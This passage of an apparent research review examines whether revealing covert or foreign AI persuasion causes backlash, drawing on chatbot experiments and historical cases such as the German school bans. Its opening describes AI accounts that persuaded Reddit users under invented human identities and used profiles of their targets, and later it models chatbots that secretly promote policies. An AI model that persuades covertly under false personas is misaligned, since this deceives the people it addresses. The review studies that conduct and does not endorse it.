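Some of those users had good reason to reconsider. Suppose a man changed his mind about a mental health policy because a trauma counsellor described what she had seen at work. When he learns that she never existed, he loses the evidence that persuaded him, so returning to his old opinion is ordinary discounting. If the comment had instead persuaded him by citing a published study that he could look up, learning that an AI wrote the comment would give him much less reason to change his mind back.

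Participants in the British experiment knew that they were talking to an AI, though they may not have known its instructions. The Reddit users had asked for persuasion on r/changemyview but learned only later that some of the persuaders were machines with invented identities and, in some cases, a profile of the person they were answering. The finding that AI labels make little difference may therefore not apply to forums like this one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a similar point about social media feeds, where people may have no way other than a label to tell who or what wrote something.

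Discovering a covert AI campaign could also make people distrust everyone they talk to online. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's report that if covert AI comments became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Another saw no reason why an argument's author should matter. If many people reacted like the first reader, a covert campaign would make honest human persuaders less effective too, even if nobody turned against the opinions it had promoted.

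The few experiments that told people about the persuasion afterwards found little sign that this reversed its effect, but not much was at stake in them. After the debriefing in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people changed their earlier decision about whether to keep their book. In the autocomplete experiment, a warning straight after writing made no measurable difference. A stronger test would recruit volunteers who had agreed in advance to some unspecified deception. After several months of covert persuasion on a subject they cared about, researchers would tell a random half of them about it, then measure everyone's opinions again, including those of a comparison group whose chatbot had never promoted anything. Learning the truth would have reversed the persuasion, and not merely undone it, if the people who were told ended up further from the chatbot's position than the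 comparison group.

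## Whether a foreign or politically hostile AI provokes identity defence

People who learn about a covert campaign often also learn who ran it. Suppose the mother discovers that the chatbot recommending the phone ban comes from a rival country or favours a political party she dislikes. She might reject its arguments even if it never pressed her, because agreeing would feel like siding with an opponent. If many people react this way, an AI system could influence people who share its country or politics but fail to influence foreigners or supporters of other parties.

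### What social identity theory predicts

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in the 1970s, holds that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. They tend to favour their own group (the in-group) over other groups (out-groups). When someone from an out-group tries to persuade them, the theory predicts that they will see that person as a representative of the other side rather than a neutral source. They should become sceptical and think of counterarguments, so the same message should persuade them less than if it came from their own side.

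This reaction should be strongest in people high in collective narcissism, which is an inflated belief in the greatness of one's group and a heightened sensitivity to outsiders who criticise the group or fail to recognise it. One item on the usual questionnaire is "My national group deserves special treatment", which a person can disagree with and still love her country.

Identity defence is easy to confuse with discounting, because an out-group source may really be biased. But someone who is only discounting should care whether the source has a reason to mislead her about the subject. She might distrust a Chinese chatbot on Taiwan but trust it on phones in schools, whereas someone defending her identity would resist it on both.

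### One chatbot with two nationalities

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested the prediction on 403 American adults in April 2026. Each person rated how much they agreed either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then read about a new AI model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were really OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the person's view over three rounds of conversation.

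The researchers scored the ratings from 0 to 100, with higher numbers closer to the chatbot's side. The average rose from 25.4 before the conversation to 35.8 after it, and the label made no reliable difference.

Participants had noticed the label and, before the conversation, rated the Chinese model lower than the American one on human-like trust, which covers honesty and concern for users (d = 0.26). They rated the two models equally on functionality trust, which covers how well a system does its job. Their lower opinion of the Chinese model's character hardly showed in their messages to it. They conceded points to both chatbots about equally often, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, four sent to the American model and six to the Chinese one.

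People high in collective narcissism changed their views less than others, whichever label they saw. Liu and colleagues suggest that such people resist anyone who tries to change their minds, foreign or not. The researchers had not predicted this result, and some related trait could explain it because they did not assign people to levels of narcissism.

One exploratory result hints at identity defence. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, the more they trusted its character, the less they moved toward its position, after the researchers controlled for participants' other ratings. Liu and colleagues speculate that a foreign AI that seems sincere may also seem sincerely committed to its makers' values. The pattern appeared in only one of four groups, and they found it after their planned analysis had failed, so it may well be due to chance.

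### How large an effect the label could have had

Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences beyond a chosen size. They set the bounds at d = 0.28 in either direction, the smallest effect they had designed the study to detect, and the test ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037). The average shift of 10.4 points was 0.59 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 17.6 points. The bound was therefore

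0.28 × 17.6 ≈ 4.9 points

This is good evidence against the idea that Americans ignore a chatbot because it is Chinese, since they would then have moved about ten points less. The test alone does not rule out a smaller reduction in persuasion. Liu and colleagues also calculated that their data were about 12 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. But that alternative included large effects as well as small ones, so this is weaker evidence against a small effect.

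The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so regression to the mean may explain part of the 10.4 points, but it should have affected both label groups equally. The researchers also excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, which is a greater risk to the comparison. This left 181 people who saw the American label and 222 who saw the Chinese one. If people who saw one label failed this check more often, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

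The label was also mild. Nobody had heard of either brand, and the introduction said both models were at "the forefront of technological achievement". Neither topic concerned national values or a dispute between the United States and China. A Chinese chatbot might meet more resistance if it argued that Americans put too much weight on individual freedom.

Real Chinese models may also give different answers from American ones. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared four models and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping more highly than the three Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese, although it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Praise for Xi might have reminded participants whose chatbot they were talking to, but GPT-4o had no instructions to praise him.

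### A chatbot said to be biased against one's party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave people a clearer reason to see a chatbot as an opponent. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' position over three rounds. Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens:

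- The first gave no information about ChatGPT.
- The second warned that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts.
- The third warned that ChatGPT had learned from material that leaned toward the party the person opposed, and might be subtly biased against their own side.
- The fourth added facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the opposing party. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

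Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken view from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among those who saw no information, 0.93 among those who saw the milder claim of hostile bias (the third screen) and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one (the fourth). The milder claim therefore cut persuasion by 23% and the stronger one by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The claim of hostile bias also reduced the share of people who abandoned the mistaken view completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

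People who saw the strongest warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, but they were not more dismissive. This fits what social identity theory predicts better than the idea that people stop listening to a source they distrust. They still moved, on average, nearly three-quarters as far toward the economists' view as people who saw no warning, so the warning weakened the persuasion but did not reverse it.

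It is less clear that they were defending their identity. Suppose a Republican supports rent control, a policy more popular on the left. If she believes ChatGPT leans left, she should find its arguments against rent control especially credible, because they go against its supposed bias. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken view fitted the person's party, which suggests that people were reacting to whose side ChatGPT seemed to be on. However, the warnings had no clearly larger effect on strong partisans or on people most hostile to the other party, in whom identity defence should be strongest. Both comparisons divide the sample into smaller groups, so neither is decisive.

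### Why a party label might matter more than a national one

The two experiments may not conflict. A 28% cut in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have been about 2.9 points, well inside the range they treated as equivalent to zero. With 403 participants, their experiment would have failed to detect a cut of that size more often than not.

If the Chinese label had less effect, this is most likely because it didn't mention bias. The mother can learn that a chatbot is Chinese without knowing why a Chinese company would mislead her about phones in schools. If she learns that it leans toward people who oppose her politics, she has a reason to check each argument for a slant. Orchinik and Rand's warning about manipulation didn't mention an out-group, yet it also roughly halved persuasion. People may therefore resist when they learn of a motive to mislead them or a lean toward the other side,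 but perhaps not when they learn only an AI's nationality or that it tends to make mistakes.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Americans feel more immediate hostility toward the other party than toward China, which may seem distant. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some people only that the chatbot is Chinese and others that the Chinese government had shaped its answers. They could similarly describe a chatbot as the work of Democrats or Republicans without mentioning bias.

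An AI that openly speaks for the other party does not always provoke hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked for ten minutes to a chatbot that represented their opponents, and the conversations made them less hostile toward the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied a chatbot's party separately from its position, so that a Democrat could hear a supposed Republican agree with her. These experiments were mainly about feelings toward opponents, and people can come to like their opponents better without adopting their views. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically defend themselves against an out-group AI, at least when it is polite.

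### Foreign governments that promote their political systems

A preference for one political system over another is closer to a value than an opinion about surveillance or rent control is. Governments have long tried to change such preferences abroad, first by radio and later by online video. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested whether these efforts succeed in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*. In 2022, they showed 6,276 people in 19 countries either two videos from Chinese state media, two from the American government, one of each, or two about nature.

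According to The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024), written by a member of the team, the Chinese videos were clearly labelled with their source. The article reports that 16% of people who watched the nature videos preferred China's political model to America's, compared with 54% of those who watched the Chinese videos and 32% of those who saw one video from each country. For the last group, SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a rise of only six percentage points.

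Those are large changes for two short videos from a foreign government, and they are evidence against a general rule that people reject foreign persuaders. But many participants may not have seen China as an opponent. The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and less well in Europe, North America and the Middle East. The United States was not among the 19 countries.

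The videos may also have changed beliefs more than values. SCCEI reports that they persuaded people mainly that China's government was effective and responsive, not that it was democratic. A viewer could value prosperity and stability as much as before but change their mind about which system delivers them. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, adds that 43% of the people who saw no political videos thought China was a democracy. Some of those who preferred its model may not have realised they were choosing authoritarian rule.

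The audience's attitudes have also changed since 2022. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 42,151 adults between February and May 2026, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States in 25 of the 36 countries and territories covered. Chinese messages may now meet less initial suspicion in many places, although people can like a country without wanting its political system.

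A later experiment on Americans did find a backlash. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) had more than 8,500 people use a copy of TikTok for four minutes. Some saw videos from Chinese state media, some saw influencers who praised China, and others saw only videos unrelated to China or politics. The influencers made people more favourable toward China. State media made people angrier. Among people who could skip videos, it also made them significantly less favourable toward China than those who saw unrelated videos. The drop was similar among people who had to watch every video, but that group was smaller and the result could be due to chance.

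This was a boomerang against a proper control group, but the videos differed in content as well as source. The state media videos that worsened views of China most criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, whereas the most persuasive influencers showed modern cities and electric cars. Americans may have liked China less because of what the state media videos said, and they might have reacted the same way to an influencer who said it. Incerti and colleagues also found no significant difference between Chinese influencers and American or European ones, so the speaker's nationality seems to have mattered little when the message was friendly, as in the conversations with "ZhengheAI". State media did not worsen Americans' views of China's economy or political system, so even here people did not reject everything the videos promoted.

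### Trust in domestic and foreign AI in China

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They asked about cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, and affective trust, which concerns emotional support and willingness to confide. On a scale from 1 to 5, DeepSeek scored only 0.08 points higher than the foreign system, ChatGPT, on cognitive trust but 0.26 points higher on affective trust.

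Its lead also depended on how much people trusted their government's handling of AI. This table gives estimates for people whose trust was one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Kind of trust in the AI | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

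This pattern resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where nationality affected trust in a model's character but not in its competence. Similarly, The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports an international poll in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but people did not trust China most. In Huang and colleagues' survey, however, people were comparing two real products, so DeepSeek may seem warmer to Chinese users because it writes better Chinese, whatever they think of its nationality.

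Interviews suggest that identity is part of the reason. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes conversations with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese systems. One said they trusted a local AI more because "it's 'ours'". A teacher said choosing one felt like supporting her own team. But some of the same people turned to ChatGPT for sensitive subjects. A graduate student who normally used DeepSeek to keep her data in China preferred ChatGPT for complaining about her university, because the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer found ChatGPT more believable on the government's shortcomings. These users trusted a foreign AI more on some questions because it was foreign, whereas a simple preference for the in-group would have led them to trust it less.

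National identity may matter more when people feel their country is under threat. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* reports a survey experiment in which messages presenting foreign technology as a threat to the nation made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* found that reminding Chinese internet users of the technological rivalry with the United States made them more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. A government or a rival company could therefore make people warier of a foreign chatbot without changing the chatbot itself.

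It is uncertain whether that would also make the chatbot less persuasive, because these studies in China measured trust, feelings and willingness to share data rather than changes in opinion. The Americans who talked to "ZhengheAI" trusted its character less but still moved toward its position.

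## When resistance to outside values spreads through a society

In the experiments described so far, most people reacted mildly when they learned that an AI was foreign or had set out to persuade them. Supporters of the backlash view can object that these people reacted alone. Outside an experiment, the mother would hear about the phone-ban chatbot from other parents, journalists and politicians, some of whom would want her to be angry. A reaction that is weak or rare when people react alone might then become strong in a society.

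The best evidence on this comes from natural experiments, in which a law or an accident of geography divides people into comparable groups. The cases below concern a language, a religious custom, a radio signal and a school subject, and none involves AI.

### The ban on German in American schools

In 1919, soon after the First World War, Indiana and Ohio banned German from elementary schools, including private and church-run ones. German Americans were the country's largest immigrant group, and many of their schools taught partly in German. Supporters of the bans expected children who learned only in English to grow up more American.

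Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, tested this by studying the sons of German immigrants who lived near the borders of Indiana and Ohio with Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law. On each side of the border, she compared men young enough to have been in school under the ban with men who were already too old. If a difference between the younger and older men appeared only in Indiana and Ohio, the ban was probably the reason.

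Among men with two German parents, the ban reduced the share who volunteered for the US Army early in the Second World War by about 7 percentage points, a large drop given that only 13% of the younger men volunteered on average. The affected men also gave their children more German names, a change Fouka compares to choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. They seemed more likely to marry other German Americans too, but this result is less secure because it appeared only after she adjusted for how many German Americans lived nearby, and a stricter statistical test did not confirm it.

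Men with a German father and a non-German mother also volunteered less, but the names they chose became, if anything, slightly less German. Fouka concludes that the ban had no clear assimilating effect on average and widened the differences between men from mixed and unmixed families.

Fouka doubts that the results merely reflect greater hostility to Germans in Indiana and Ohio than in neighbouring states, because Michigan had a similar campaign against German, and because hostility peaked during the war, when it should have affected the older men at least as much. The ban also had no detectable effect on whether Italian Americans volunteered. Still, the comparison rests on only four states, and something else could have happened to young German Americans in two of them.

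Another study, however, found that English-only school laws hardly changed immigrant children's fluency, schooling or later service in the army on average, according to SIOE, an academic society for the economics of institutions. Both findings could be right, because the average covered children from many immigrant groups, most of whom had no school network of their own to lose. It could easily have hidden a strong reaction among the sons of two German parents.

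### The ban on headscarves in French schools

In 2004, France banned conspicuous religious symbols, including Muslim headscarves, from state schools. *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, by Abdelgadir and Fouka, examined how the ban affected Muslim girls. They already trailed other girls in secondary education, and the gap more than doubled after the ban, according to a summary from the Economic Research Forum (2019). In the longer term, fewer Muslim women worked and they were less independent. The ban seems to have had these effects by making Muslims feel more discriminated against and by presenting their religion as incompatible with being French.

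These results show that the ban hindered integration, which is not quite the same as changing values. A girl who leaves school because she may not wear her headscarf there could be as religious as she was before. Comparing Muslim girls with non-Muslim girls also cannot, by itself, separate the ban's effects from those of other pressures on French Muslims in those years.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

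Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio still carried nationalist programmes for listeners in Serbia, and its signal happened to reach some Croatian villages near the border. Serbian and Croatian are about as similar as British and American English, and many Croats listened, partly to hear singers they remembered from Yugoslavia.

For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to 139 of these villages and found that 16 could receive the Serbian stations. In the 2007 election, reception raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties, which averaged 7%, by 2.3 percentage points. Villages with reception were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have anti-Serbian graffiti in the centre. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference to how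 people voted.

To check the result, the researchers had 80 Croatian students listen to 15 minutes of radio. Students who heard an extract from Serbian public radio along with songs, including one devoted to a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes, felt less warmly toward Serbs than students who heard only Croatian radio. A more neutral Serbian station generally had a smaller effect. Neither Serbian station changed the students' feelings about Hungarians or Bosnians.

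The researchers estimate that the broadcasts changed the votes of only 3% to 4% of the people they reached. In an experiment with 200 listeners, that would be about seven people, and a researcher could easily mistake the effect for chance. But it was enough to raise the extreme parties' vote by about a third, in a country where a party needs 5% of the vote to win a seat. So a reaction that is rare among individuals can matter a great deal to a society, even before anyone passes it on.

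The kind of reaction is less clear. Reactance is an unlikely explanation, because the broadcasters were probably not trying to persuade Croats of anything, and a listener who felt pushed could change the station. Identity defence fits better, and so does ordinary learning, because a Croat who hears Serbian public radio honour an alleged war criminal has some reason to think that Serbia is still dangerous.

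### Chinese textbooks that changed students' views

Official teaching can also succeed. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks, which the government openly intended to shape students' beliefs. Provinces adopted the books in different years and gave them only to students entering high school, so students one year apart in the same province could study different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students and compared those who had used the new books with those who had used the old ones.

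Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes moved by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. The change began with the first cohort to use the new books and was also present among students who had left school earlier, so it seems to have lasted at least a few years.

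The textbooks did not significantly change students' sense of national identity or their willingness to work with ethnic minorities. Students' views on the environment moved slightly away from what the textbooks promoted, though this could be chance. Students invested less in risky assets but were not clearly more active in politics. As with the AI experiments, the effect on particular attitudes is better established than any effect on deeper commitments.

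Some students may have told the researchers what they thought the government wanted to hear. But many gave the police and local officials low ratings for trustworthiness, and students had the same reason to be cautious whichever textbook they had used. Students at one elite university may also differ from other young people in China. Peking University has a reputation for critical discussion, so its students might have been harder to persuade than most.

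### What the backlashes had in common

| Case | Compulsory? | How visible was it? | Source | Group identity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ban | Yes | The law named the language | Government, after a war with Germany | Singled out a minority | Less volunteering and more German names |
| Headscarf ban | Yes | The ban applied in public, every school day | Secular government | Restricted a minority's religious dress | Wider gap in schooling |
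| Serbian radio | No | The stations were openly Serbian | Former enemy | Reminded listeners of a recent war | More extreme nationalist votes |
| Chinese textbooks | Yes | Students knew the course was official | Own government | Singled out no group | Attitudes moved toward the textbooks |

The three cases of backlash all involved a group with a strong identity and a source its members could see as hostile. Compulsion does not explain the pattern, since Chinese students had to study the new books and Croats did not have to listen to the radio. Visibility does not explain it either, because all four influences were visible.

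Brehm's model helps explain the difference between the two school policies. German American parents had been free to choose German teaching for decades before they lost that choice. Chinese students had never chosen their politics textbook, and the new one replaced another that was just as compulsory, so they had no freedom to defend.

Four cases that differ in so many ways cannot prove this explanation. Researchers are also more likely to write about a policy that backfired than about one that did nothing. Fouka (2023) lists similar policies with other results, including nineteenth-century French schooling, which made the population more uniform, and teaching in Catalan, which strengthened Catalan identity after the Franco dictatorship. The Catalan case fits the pattern, because schools were restoring the language of the region's own majority. The French case shows that a government can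 sometimes impose a common culture.

A covert campaign through a popular chatbot could persuade people while it lasted, as the Chinese textbooks did, and provoke a backlash once people learned who was behind it, as Serbian radio did. A domestic company promoting a phone ban would probably never provoke the same reaction as a hostile government promoting its own religion or political system, even if both used identical methods.

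### Threats and criticism between countries

Governments sometimes become more stubborn when other governments put pressure on them. *Coercion and Provocation* examines why threats often seem to make a government less willing to give way, even though they worsen the consequences of holding out. It proposes an explanation based on reputation and honour. A government that yields may look weak, and others may then threaten it again.

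This resembles reactance but works differently. A student in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment could restore her freedom by privately changing her mind, while a government protecting its reputation needs others to see it resist. It might defy a threat even if none of its officials felt a personal urge to do so. *Coercion and Provocation* also considers more ordinary explanations. For example, the threatened government may have been more determined all along than observers assumed.

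Foreign criticism of a country's human rights record can have a similar effect. The political scientist Rochelle Terman studied this using survey experiments and data from many countries. In an essay for Public Seminar, she writes that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and effective, whereas criticism from rivals often provokes defiance. But rivals criticise each other much more readily. Part of the difference may arise because governments condemn their rivals even when they have no hope of changing them.

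*State shaming often ineffective*, an interview with Terman published by Stanford's research centre CISAC, describes how Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed an anti-homosexuality law in front of the international media after Barack Obama had warned him against it. A Ugandan journalist said the public threat was "the very reason he chose to go ahead and sign the bill". Nobody can know whether Museveni would have signed without the threat, and he may have had domestic reasons to do so. Uganda's constitutional court later annulled the law on procedural grounds, but Terman thinks his defiance had by then made hostility to homosexuality part of the country's national identity.

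If that is right, defiance can change values in a way that a single angry reaction cannot. People with no strong opinion on an issue may come to see one side as the patriotic one, and may still see it that way after they have forgotten the original dispute.

### How leaders spread a reaction

Leaders can gain from a backlash, so they have a reason to encourage one. Terman suggests in the CISAC interview that Vladimir Putin may have promoted Russia's law against "gay propaganda" partly because he expected Western governments to condemn it and Russians to resent the condemnation.

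An experiment in *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) shows why publicity is important. In June 2021, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 people in China which of three news stories they would like to read. About a third chose "The U.S. condemns China's COVID-19 response", and these people were less nationalist than the rest. He then randomly assigned everyone, whatever they had chosen, to read either the American criticism or an article about monster films.

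The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points out of 100 and with local government by 4.8. They also became 5.2 points more inclined to call China democratic. If people read only what they choose, then, American criticism should provoke little backlash in China. If the government puts it on every front page, it reaches the two-thirds who would have avoided it, and average satisfaction with the central government should rise by about

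0.66 × 3 ≈ 2 points

Those readers rallied round their country but did not reject the criticism outright. Their opinion of how China had handled the outbreak hardly changed, and they became 5 to 6 points more supportive of independent inquiries into it.

The same could happen with a chatbot. A politician could make an issue of a foreign company's covert campaign by telling millions of people who had never used its product. Some of them would probably be angry on its users' behalf. But Gruffydd-Jones's results suggest that some of this anger might turn into support for the politician rather than opposition to whatever the chatbot had promoted.

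### How members of a group influence one another

People also adjust what they say to those around them. An Inside Story review of Terman's book notes that people can criticise their own group in private and still object when outsiders do so in public. Once an issue has become a test of loyalty, politicians who agree with the foreign critics risk appearing to give in to an enemy. Ordinary people may keep quiet for the same reason. The mother might still think the chatbot had a point about phones but not say so at a school meeting. Other parents would then hear only from opponents of the ban and might conclude that everyone opposed it.

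Fouka explains the German American backlash by arguing that when schools stopped teaching in German, parents who cared about their heritage made more effort to pass it on at home. This alone might have made up for only part of what the children had lost. But those children also met others whose parents had done the same, which made it more rewarding to be German, and the combined effect could exceed that of the original lessons. Fouka's 2023 slides offer some direct evidence that families and churches compensated in this way, including figures on Sunday schools and on church services in German.

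A simple illustration shows how much such feedback could add. Suppose a scandal moves every parent in a town 1 point against the phone ban. Suppose also that each parent moves a further 0.6 points for every point that the others move. The first point leads to another 0.6, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total is

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 points

If parents influenced each other less, at 0.2 points instead of 0.6, the total would be only 1.25.

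Support for the ban would have spread in the same way if the chatbot had convinced some parents and they had talked to their friends. Feedback favours the backlash only if opponents of the ban speak more freely than supporters, or if people find it harder to disagree with opponents. That is plausible after a scandal, because supporters risk seeming to side with the manipulator, but none of these studies measured it.

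Fouka's results also suggest that parents mattered more than peers. The effect on children's names was stronger in counties where German Americans were a smaller share of the population, even though children there had fewer German friends. She suggests that parents there tried harder to pass on a German identity because they could not rely on the community to do so. The effect was also stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially committed to German schooling. Resistance may therefore be strongest where a group is small, committed and afraid of disappearing.

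### Why one-session experiments miss the spread

Most of the AI experiments in earlier sections compared people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who did not. This comparison works only if the second group is unaffected. In a real scandal, people who had never used the chatbot would hear about it too. If the news moved everyone 5 points against the phone ban, the difference between the two groups would stay the same, and researchers who measured only that difference would miss the entire backlash.

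The experiments were also too short to capture this kind of resistance. The boys Fouka studied were at school around 1920, and the effects appeared when they named their children and, two decades later, when they decided whether to fight Germany. A participant who talks to a chatbot for ten minutes and then answers a questionnaire has no time to argue with her neighbours, hear a politician's speech or decide what to teach her son.

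To measure the spread, researchers would have to compare whole communities, as DellaVigna and colleagues did when they compared villages rather than individual listeners. They could recruit willing towns, reveal a harmless covert campaign in a random half of them, and survey both residents who had used the chatbot and those who had not.

Such a study would need many more people, because neighbours tend to resemble each other and each extra person in the same town adds less information. Suppose researchers surveyed 50 people per town and differences between towns accounted for 5% of the variation in opinion. The required sample would grow by a factor of

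1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

To detect a difference of d = 0.2, researchers would need about 1,380 people in each group instead of 400, or 28 towns with the campaign revealed and 28 without.

### How large a backlash would cancel the persuasion

Without such a study, it is still possible to work out how strong a public reaction would have to be. The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose 30% of a population use a chatbot that secretly promotes a policy. After its instructions become public, they keep an average shift of 6.3 points toward that policy, the figure from the British experiment in which people saw a chatbot's instructions. Across the whole population, this raises average support by

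0.30 × 6.3 = 1.89 points

For the average to return to its starting point, the other 70% would have to move the opposite way by

1.89 ÷ 0.70 = 2.7 points

Because the non-users outnumber the users, they could cancel the persuasion by moving less than half as far in the opposite direction. Any larger reaction would leave the policy less popular than before the campaign.

The most doubtful assumption is the 6.3 points, because people in the British experiment read the instructions before they talked to the chatbot and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. People who discover a covert campaign later might keep much less of the shift if they feel betrayed or learn that the chatbot invented its evidence, or nearly all of it if they have forgotten where they heard the arguments. This table shows how far non-users would have to move in each case. It uses the 12.6-point shift among people in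 the British experiment who saw no disclosure.

| Share of people who used the chatbot | If users keep 3 points | If users keep 6.3 points | If users keep 12.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 18.9 |

It is easy for a backlash to cancel the effect of a campaign that reaches few people, but very hard once the campaign reaches most of the population, because few unpersuaded people remain. The calculation also assumes that users do not join the backlash and that all non-users hear the news. If only half of the non-users heard the news in the 30% case, that half would have to move by 5.4 points.

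A reaction of 2.7 points is plausible. Among the Chinese readers who had not wanted to see American criticism, one short article shifted support for their government and country by 3 to 5 points but barely changed opinions of the criticised policy. Non-users of the chatbot might likewise become angry with its owner, or more loyal to whichever politician exposed it, without changing their view of the policy.

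Even if the average returned to its starting point, users and non-users would be 9 points further apart, because users would have moved 6.3 points one way and non-users 2.7 points the other. If the chatbot appealed mainly to the young, or to people in cities, that gap could become a new division between generations or regions.
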